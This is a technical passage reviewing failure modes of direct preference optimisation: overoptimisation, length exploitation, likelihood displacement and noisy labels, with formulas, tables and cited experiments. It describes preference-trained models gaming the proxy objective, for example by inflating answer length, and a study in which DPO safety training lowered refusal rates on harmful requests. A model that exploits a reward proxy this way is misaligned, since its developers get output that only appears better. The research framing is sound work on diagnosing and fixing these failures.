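IPO degraded less than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. The summarisers that Agarwal and colleagues trained showed the same difference. IPO's finite target is a doubtful explanation. SLiC also lacks DPO's infinite target, since it gives no reward for widening a margin beyond 1, yet it performed about as badly as DPO. One difference between IPO and SLiC is that only IPO narrows a margin that has overshot the target.

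Larger models also degraded less. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model than the others, won fewer comparisons and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined.

### The shape of the decline

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ for two fitted constants, it is

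$$W(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The formula gives zero for the untrained model, so it makes most sense as the improvement over that model. The improvement peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. If $t$ is the distance travelled as a multiple of $d^*$, the share of the peak improvement that remains is

$$\frac{W(d)}{W(d^*)} = t\,(1-\ln t)$$

whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The exact shape is uncertain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted the win rates about equally well. The table compares the two curves.

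| KL divergence, relative to the best value | Improvement kept, fitted formula | Improvement kept, quadratic in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

On both curves, going past the peak is worse than stopping short of it by the same factor, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should prefer to stop early.

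### Label accuracy as a guide to win rate

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a checkpoint's label accuracy and its win rate for DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak one, but only because larger models both fit the labels better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the relationship disappeared. Training loss predicted win rate no better, whereas in ordinary pretraining a lower loss reliably goes with a better model.

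This lack of correlation would arise if accuracy rose steadily while the win rate rose and then fell. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows this pattern within a single epoch of DPO. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses at each stage. Accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling.

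The accuracy in that experiment is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Label accuracy, which counts shifts relative to the reference model, is easier to raise. Most of the well-known tuned models the researchers tested, such as Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, had ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. In a longer run of five epochs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

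This follows from the formula for the loss. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability $c$ points higher, the ranking changes only when the loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the bridge summaries, where $c$ is 4 and β is 0.1, the threshold is 0.513, which is easy to reach. For two long answers with a gap of 40, the loss must fall below 0.018. A low average loss can therefore leave most of the model's original rankings in place. Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that the answers are bad, since longer answers have lower probabilities whatever their quality, and the researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

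Overoptimisation also occurs outside the Pythia models. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogues in *Ultra-DPO*, whose main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5.2 as the judge. As the KL divergence grew, label accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. The win rate of an RLHF run did not fall over the range they tested, but DPO's win rate, before it began to fall, was higher than RLHF's at the same KL divergence.

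He and colleagues also found that answers can improve while label accuracy doesn't. When they trained on increasing shares of the dataset, label accuracy levelled off once they used about half of the data, but the win rate kept improving.

All these experiments use models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The results of Rafailov and colleagues suggest that much larger models might degrade less, but their largest model is too small to test this.

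### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give two reasons why the DPO loss can fall without the win rate rising. First, the training pairs don't represent what the policy writes. Second, even on pairs that do, predicting preferences is a different task from writing preferred answers.

The bridge example illustrates both if we add a third summary, which falsely reports that the council has already demolished Mill Bridge. Labellers prefer the cautious summary to the confident one 73% of the time, and they prefer each of these to the false one at least 95% of the time. The training data compares only the cautious and confident summaries, and β is 1.

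| | Cautious | Confident | False | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Policy A | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.582 | 54% |
| Policy B | 30% | 11% | 59% | 0.582 | 29% |
| Policy C | 86% | 4% | 10% | 0.855 | 59% |

Policies A and B favour the cautious summary over the confident one by the same ratio, so they have the same loss, which is the lowest possible on this data. But B mostly writes the false summary, which appears in none of the pairs. The next section covers how real training runs move probability to such answers.

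Policy C has a worse loss than the untrained model but the best win rate. Its loss is high because its implicit rewards put the chance that labellers will choose the cautious summary at 95%, when they choose it 73% of the time. The same overconfidence makes C write the better summary more often. Fresh pairs that included the false summary would expose the flaw in B, but C's loss would still be no lower than A's.

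In an experiment on the OpenAssistant dataset, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model and used it both to relabel the pairs and to score the results. This ruled out a difference between the labeller and the judge as a cause of disappointing win rates. They also calculated the win rate that each method should reach if training found its ideal policy. DPO came close to that win rate when β was large but fell well short when β was small. In theory, a small β should have given the best results, so the shortfall must come from the training itself or from information missing from the pairs.

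### How a slight preference for length grows

Length is the best-documented shortcut. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured answers in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, however, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers.

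A rough calculation shows how such a small difference can have such a large effect. Suppose training only multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{cL}$, where $L$ is its length, and rescales the results to sum to one. With $D$ for the extra length of the preferred answer in a pair, the margin is $\beta c D$, and for small margins the average loss is about

$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta c\,\mathbb{E}[D]}{2} \;+\; \frac{(\beta c)^2\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]}{8}$$

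This is lowest when $\beta c = 2\,\mathbb{E}[D]/\mathbb{E}[D^2]$. In the dialogues, $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is 3.9 and lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, $\mathbb{E}[D^2]$ is about 10,900 and the best $\beta c$ is about 0.0007. Such a slight preference for length lowers the loss by less than 0.001.

What the model writes, however, depends on $c$ alone, which is ten times larger than $\beta c$ when β is 0.1. If the reference model's answers have exponentially distributed lengths with a mean of 80 tokens, the new mean is

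$$\frac{1}{1/80 - c} = \frac{1}{0.0125 - 0.0072} \approx 190$$

With a β of 0.5, the mean length rises only to about 90 tokens. With a β of 0.05, the formula has no finite answer, so the model would keep writing until it reached its length limit. The assumptions are crude, and the close match between the result for a β of 0.1 and what Park and colleagues observed is partly luck. But the calculation shows that length can double with almost no change in the loss. It also applies to RLHF, where the best policy also divides the reward by β.

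Park and colleagues similarly found that length had little or no relationship with the implicit reward on answers in the dataset, but explained 30–46% of the variation in that reward on answers the trained policies wrote. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on held-out pairs would have missed the relationship with length.

### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting a penalty, here $\lambda$ points per token, from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives the loss

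$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin} + \lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer. With a λ of 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, because its length already accounts for part of the preference. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73.

The correction made the answers much shorter. It raised the win rate slightly on dialogues and lowered it slightly on summaries, though neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer at equal length. Corrected models with a small β had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries than uncorrected models with a β of 0.5, whose answers were about as long.

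GPT-4, the judge in these comparisons, also tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the win rates GPT-4 gave to 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. GPT-4 may therefore have undervalued the corrected models, and some of DPO's early rise in win rate may reflect length rather than quality.

A later correction, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood so that length has less influence. It reports better overall performance, with answers 10–40% shorter.

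Park and colleagues suspected that DPO peaks so early because of length. On dialogues, with a β of 0.1, the ordinary run nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at the same point. The length-corrected run kept improving over two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary run, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

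This explanation is incomplete. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, its win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, possibly more sharply than before. The penalised model also did worse than ordinary DPO when it was close to the reference model. Length must therefore be only one of several traits that DPO can exaggerate, and a length penalty does not correct the others.

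Rafailov and colleagues also found that answer length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and more when the policy had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that helps it predict the labels. This is plausible, because a model can favour long answers without understanding them, but they didn't test it directly.

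### Telling overfitting from overoptimisation

An overfitted model predicts new labels poorly, while an overoptimised one may predict them very well and still write worse answers. The table lists the typical signs of each.

| | Label accuracy on held-out pairs | Loss on held-out pairs | Win rate of newly written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful training | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Overfitting | Stalls or falls | Rises | May rise or fall |
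| Overoptimisation | Holds steady or rises | Often still falls | Stalls or falls |

Overfitting and overoptimisation can occur in the same run. In the five-epoch run in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the validation loss eventually rose, which is a sign of overfitting. In the single-epoch run, the win rate fell while the test loss was still improving, which suggests overoptimisation.

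To detect overfitting, developers can set aside preference pairs and measure the loss and label accuracy on them. Overfitting often shows up in the loss first. If the margin on a wrongly ranked pair goes from −1 to −5, the loss on that pair rises from 1.3 to 5.0, but label accuracy doesn't change. The pairs set aside should have different prompts from those in training, or the model may do well on them because it has seen the prompts. Even with different prompts, these pairs can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers.

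To detect overoptimisation, developers have to look at what the model writes. They can save several checkpoints, have each one answer prompts from outside the training data, and compare the answers with those of the starting model. If answers can be marked right or wrong, the share of correct ones is a more reliable measure than a judge's opinion. Average answer length and KL divergence from the starting model are easier to track. A sharp rise in either is a reason to read the answers, though it doesn't prove they have become worse.

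Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss, which requires a fairly large set of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts in their experiments, which left a six-point margin of error. Halving that margin would take about 1,000 prompts. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to be too high by chance, so the final model needs another test on new prompts.

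### What early stopping and a larger β cost

Stopping after a quarter of an epoch leaves three quarters of the labels unused. That can be a loss, since He and colleagues found that more data kept improving the win rate when they retuned each method for each amount of data. Stopping at an early peak can also miss improvements that take longer to learn. Park and colleagues would have missed most of the improvement from their length-corrected run if they had stopped it after a tenth of an epoch, where ordinary DPO peaked.

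A larger β lets the developer use all the data, but it also shrinks the behaviour changes the developer wants. Park and colleagues' models with a β of 0.5 avoided the longest answers but had much lower win rates than length-corrected models with a smaller β. Length also explains more of the implicit reward when the policy stays close to the reference model, so a larger β may produce a model that changes little, and mostly in the length of its answers.

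The choice between a stronger KL penalty and earlier stopping may matter less than how far the policy moves in total. In the RLHF experiments of Gao and colleagues, the two had the same effect because the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. The curve that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to DPO also predicts the win rate from KL divergence alone, which suggests that something similar holds for DPO.

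A well-chosen DPO model can perform about as well as RLHF despite overoptimisation. In the main comparison on dialogues by He and colleagues, DPO beat the starting model 84% of the time, and four RLHF methods beat it 81% to 85% of the time.

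## Falling probability of preferred answers

In the last version of the bridge example, Policy B reached the lowest possible DPO loss while mostly writing a summary that appeared in none of the pairs. Something similar happens in real training, where even the preferred answers often lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

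The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and very different policies can have the same difference. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. Their implicit rewards are log 0.5 = −0.69 and log 0.1 = −2.30, so the margin is 1.61 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The preferred answer is now half as likely as before, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to unlabelled answers.

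| Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference model) | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 4% | 76% | 0.18 |
| 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.18 |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 99.94% | 0.18 |

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that, because of the logarithm, lowering the probability of the rejected answer tends to widen the margin more than raising that of the preferred one. If both answers start at 10%, lowering the rejected answer to 5% widens the margin by 0.69, while raising the preferred answer to 15% widens it by only 0.41.

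### Many policies with the same loss

In their study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many policies can have the same loss on a finite set of pairs. They list the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of every possible answer in a vector $v$. The margin on a pair is then $\beta\, q \cdot v$, where $q$ has a 1 for the preferred answer, a −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere.

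A dataset has far fewer pairs than there are possible answers, so many nonzero vectors $u$ satisfy $q \cdot u = 0$ for every pair. Adding such a $u$ to $v$ changes the policy but none of the margins. The simplest such $u$ lowers both answers in a pair by the same amount. The probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability goes to an answer that appears in no pair, which doesn't affect the margins either.

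Their smallest example has one prompt and three answers. One label prefers the first answer to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them is therefore optimal, but so is one that puts almost all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Changing β doesn't help, because the best margin is zero at every β. The contradictory labels only ensure that the loss has a finite minimum. As the table shows, probability can also move to the third answer at any given margin when there is only one label.

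RLHF has a version of this problem, since its reward model could also score the third answer much too high. But if the reward model scored all three answers equally, the best policy would be the reference model. In DPO, the third answer gains probability whenever the other two lose it.

To see how this freedom affects training, Rafailov and colleagues built a tree of 27 possible paths, with three choices at each of three steps. They trained a small recurrent network on three demonstration paths and then on a single preference pair, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with three values of β. Paths outside the pair gained a lot of probability, which became concentrated on a few of them, while the preferred path often lost probability. The DPO results were noisy, and in one run the preferred path kept much of its probability. Using only one pair makes this a deliberately extreme case, but the experiment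 shows that displacement doesn't require a large language model.

### Why training lowers the preferred answer

Many policies have the same loss, but this doesn't explain why training leads to the bad ones. The DPO gradient pushes the preferred answer up, and if every answer had its own parameter, the preferred answer's probability would never fall. A small step of size $\eta$ would change its log-probability by the non-negative amount $\eta\,(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l)$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

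In a language model, however, answers share parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 \;-\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred answer up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. This side effect is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. The preferred answer loses probability when the second term exceeds the first. This can happen only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient, which is often the case when that answer is longer or less probable.

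Razin and colleagues showed this with single-token answers. They used prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
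|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Mainly variants of "Yes", and some of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability benign when the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, as when "yes" replaces "Yes". It calls the fall catastrophic when those answers are much worse, as when a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts answering "Yes".

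A simplified example shows how this reversal can happen. Suppose one internal number measures how affirmative the answer should be, and each unit increase changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. Training can favour "No" over "Never" by raising this number, but that also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. If the initial probabilities are 90% for "No" and 5% for each of the others, raising the number by 2 changes them to 25% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 75% for "Yes". At a β of 0.1, this only reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.60, so training would continue to raise the number.

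Real models can also adjust the parameters for each token separately, which counteracts the effect. Razin and colleagues include both influences in their theorem. They found similar falls in probability when they used IPO and when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

*MaPPO* (2025) and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describe another explanation, the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer also takes probability from most other answers and concentrates it on the ones the model already favours. But Razin and colleagues prove that in the simple model other researchers used to derive this effect, the upward push on the preferred answer always outweighs it. Squeezing may help determine where the lost probability goes, but it doesn't fully explain why the preferred answer loses it. Gopalan and colleagues show that displacement can also occur at the exact minimum of the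 loss, whatever path training takes, when the policy is too limited to fit the preferences.

### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model reads an answer, it produces an internal vector at each token. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

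$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition but the opposite sign, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The score is an approximation because the exact theorem weights each pair of tokens differently and treats the internal vectors as if training could adjust them freely.

The CHES score still predicted these falls well in practice. Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of preferred answers, while the groups with the lowest scores had gains. The rejected answer was often the longer one in pairs with high scores, which fits the gradient argument.

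In the same experiment, edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, was not a useful guide to which pairs cause displacement. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had proposed the measure and, according to Razin and colleagues, showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. Both findings can hold if nearly identical answers are likely to cause displacement but edit distance predicts it poorly in ordinary datasets.

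Maths datasets contain many nearly identical pairs, and *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that some differ by a single token. Suppose two solutions are the same except that one has 48 where the other has 47. The text before the number cancels out of the margin, but the text after it doesn't because its probability is conditioned on a different number in each solution.

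Suppose the next word has a probability of 90% after the correct number and 70% after the wrong one. The gradient on a word's score is one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the word up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.3 in the second. If the model barely distinguishes the contexts, the larger downward push lowers the word's probability in both. DPO can therefore teach the model the right number while making the rest of the correct solution less likely.

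The weight on such a pair also stays high. In Mao and colleagues' example, the model gives the correct token a probability of 80% and the wrong one 5%, a ratio of 16. They give the gap in log-likelihood as 1.2, apparently using a base-10 logarithm. With the natural logarithm that DPO uses, the gap is 2.8. If the reference model gave the two tokens equal probabilities, the margin at a β of 0.1 is 0.28 and the weight is still 0.43. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the rejected solution long after the model has learned the distinction. A larger β would reduce the weight sooner, but it could make the model underfit pairs whose answers differ more.

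### A refusal model that refuses less

The most worrying measurement comes from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues used Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They sampled two answers from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

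After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The only purpose of the training was to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness didn't cause the drop.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" over "Never" because the loss lowers the probability of one refusal, and the probability of other refusals falls with it. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, but so did training only on pairs in which both answers complied. DPO didn't have this problem with a different set of answers to the same prompts, written by various models and labelled by human raters, and the preferred answers in that set gained probability.

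Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully on many general tasks, which suggests that displacement is often benign. Both models in these experiments are also small, so the results don't mean that safety training with DPO usually backfires. But the models themselves wrote all the answers used in the failed runs, so collecting pairs from the model being trained doesn't prevent the problem.

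### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the preferred answers should lose some probability. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before running DPO, so these answers look roughly like samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

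which is never positive. Any change to the policy lowers the average, even an improvement. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer and a mediocre one equally often, and both appear among the preferred answers because each beat something worse. If training raises the good answer to 80% and lowers the mediocre one to 20%, the average log-ratio is −0.22.

The argument applies to typical preferred answers, not to the particular ones in the training data. A model could memorise those and make them all more probable, so a rise in their probability may be a sign of overfitting. The argument also doesn't explain every fall. In the single-token experiments, "No" lost nearly all its probability on a prompt where it was the only preferred answer.

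Win rates support the view that some fall in the probability of preferred answers is harmless. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate of their summarisers against the fall in the implicit reward of held-out preferred answers, the win rate rose before it declined. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A reward model judged their answers to 433 prompts, and the models that gave the preferred answers an intermediate probability did best. Shi and colleagues suggest that a slight fall helps because it makes the answers more varied. But models that gave the preferred answers a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall.

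Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, the implicit reward of the preferred answers under DPO rose at first and then fell to about +2. A positive reward means these answers were still more probable than under the reference model, so this is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The reward of the rejected answers fell to about −25, which accounted for most of the margin.

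### When a fall is harmful

Whether a fall does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. In the first example, the preferred answer loses five percentage points and unlabelled answers gain 14. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores 0, average quality improves when those unlabelled answers have an average score above 5/14, or about 0.36. The average could easily be higher than that for a birthday message, which has many good versions, but is less likely to be for a maths problem, where most other answers are wrong.

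*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on maths and reasoning, and gives the small number of correct answers as a reason displacement does damage there. The effect varies between models. Mao and colleagues compared models trained on general instructions using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After DPO, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.5% for Llama 3 8B but hardly changed for Mistral 7B (42.7% to 42.2%) or Gemma 2 9B (87.9% to 88.5%). The fall for Llama may have causes other than displacement, since the training pairs were not maths problems chosen to test it.

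A developer can look for harm by sampling answers during training and checking what has replaced the preferred ones. Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs that need no judge. The first is a reversal in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten most likely next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy first rose as probability spread to more alternatives, then fell as the model came to favour other tokens over those in the preferred answers. Win rates often began to decline at the same point. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the text more random and can make a model mix languages.

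### What the remedies add and what they cost

The main remedies either add something to the loss or change the data.

| Remedy | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$ to the loss | Also teaches the flaws of the preferred answer |
| DPO-Positive | Subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability | Penalises harmless falls too |
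| Filtering similar pairs | Removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement | Discards labels, possibly most of them |
| Proximalised preference optimisation | Adds comparisons with all unlabelled answers combined | Cannot tell good unlabelled answers from bad ones |

The supervised term lowers the loss when the preferred answer becomes more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the first example, halving the preferred answer's probability adds $0.69\lambda$ to the loss and lowers the DPO part by 0.51, so the total loss rises if λ exceeds about 0.74. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used such a term. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. But in Shi and colleagues' tests, it had little effect on performance unless it changed the probability of the preferred answers, and raising that probability too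 far could make performance worse.

*Smaug* introduced DPO-Positive, which only intervenes when the preferred answer drops below its starting probability. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\text{margin} \;-\; \beta\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

With a λ of 5, the policy in the first example has a loss of 2.00 instead of 0.18, which is far above its starting loss. The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 10% to 5%, the loss still ends up below its starting value if the rejected answer's probability falls below about 0.16%. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a better answer has replaced the preferred one.

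Razin and colleagues filtered the training data, which leaves the loss unchanged. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs with DPO raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more, so the full benefit required discarding at least 85% of the data. Filtering may also remove useful pairs, such as the pairs of similar feedback messages that Scarlatos and colleagues used to train their maths tutor.

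Mao and colleagues say that adding a supervised term to the loss and removing pairs with small edit distances both prevent collapse on maths data but often lead to poor results on question-answering benchmarks. Their evidence on supervised terms is mixed. On Arena-Hard, SLiC with such a term scored 49.1 against DPO's 60.4 with Llama 3, but 28.9 against 29.8 with Mistral. SLiC also differs from DPO in its main loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term.

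Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, try to restore the missing constraint. They show that the DPO loss splits into a part that uses the labels and a part that keeps the policy near the reference model. The second part doesn't need labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. As a result, it doesn't penalise a fall in probability shared by both answers in a pair.

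Covering every answer separately is impossible, so Guo and colleagues combine all the unlabelled answers into one. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. For preference pairs, the loss also includes comparisons between each labelled answer and the combined one, with the labels split 50–50. Among the policies in the first example with a DPO loss of 0.18, these comparisons favour the one that gives the preferred answer a probability of about 21%, the rejected answer 4% and all other answers together 75%. They also set a finite target for a pair whose labels all agree.

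In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the new method raised the probability of the preferred answers. On Anthropic's dialogues at a β of 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while the new method's answer length and win rate stayed steady. They also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and compared each method's best result across several values of β. The new method scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and DPO scored 19.2. On three other benchmarks, covering science questions and truthfulness, the two methods were within about half a point of each other.

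This approach treats all unlabelled answers alike, so probability can move from good ones to bad ones without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because nearly all unlabelled answers start with a very low probability. But any particular long answer is improbable, so the unlabelled answers together cover almost everything a language model writes.

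## How the quality of preference data limits DPO

The remedies for displacement leave the labels unchanged, but the labels can be a poor guide to the task objective for three reasons. Labellers make random mistakes, they may consistently judge by a criterion other than the task objective, and they may compare answers so similar that the choice between them carries little information. Collecting more labels largely corrects for random mistakes and helps slowly when the answers are nearly equal. When labellers use the wrong criterion, more labels make the problem worse because DPO learns that criterion more reliably.

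The table shows the chance that most labels favour the better of two summaries. In the first case, 90% of careful readers would choose the better summary, but labellers record a fifth of all choices the wrong way round. In the second, labellers like a definite summary slightly more than a faithful one, so they choose the faithful one 38% of the time. In the third, the other summary is barely worse, and labellers choose the better one 52% of the time.

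| Number of labels | Random mistakes | Wrong criterion | Nearly equal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 38% | 52% |
| 11 | 96% | 20% | 55% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 0.6% | 66% |

Few developers collect 101 labels on one pair, but the same arithmetic applies when one trait separates the answers in 101 different pairs.

### Random mistakes

If a share $p$ of careful labellers would prefer an answer, and each label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, the observed share is

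$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If one answer is truly preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed preference is 74%. DPO's target margin, the log-odds of the preference, then falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The order of the two answers stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, strong preferences shrink the most. A 60% preference keeps about 60% of its log-odds, while a 99% preference keeps only 29%, and no preference can look stronger than 80%. DPO therefore loses much of the difference between a clear improvement and a slight one.

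With unlimited labels, how much random mistakes change what the model writes depends on β. If the reference model gives both answers an equal chance and β is 1, the best policy writes the better answer 74% of the time with the mistakes and 90% without them. At a β of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Random mistakes therefore do the most harm when labels are scarce or the model is flexible enough to memorise the wrong ones.

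*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20–40% in preference data, whether people or language models did the labelling. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for Anthropic's dialogues. *RE-PO* attributes the noise to a mixture of errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile labellers. These rates are hard to interpret because "noise" often includes ambiguous comparisons as well as mistakes. A 74–26 split could come from a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, or from careful labellers who divide 74–26. The right margin is 2.20 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, and a developer can't tell from the split alone which case applies.

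### Smoothing the labels or correcting for mistakes

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed in 2023, treats every label as slightly doubtful. Write $m$ for the margin and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair. The conservative loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

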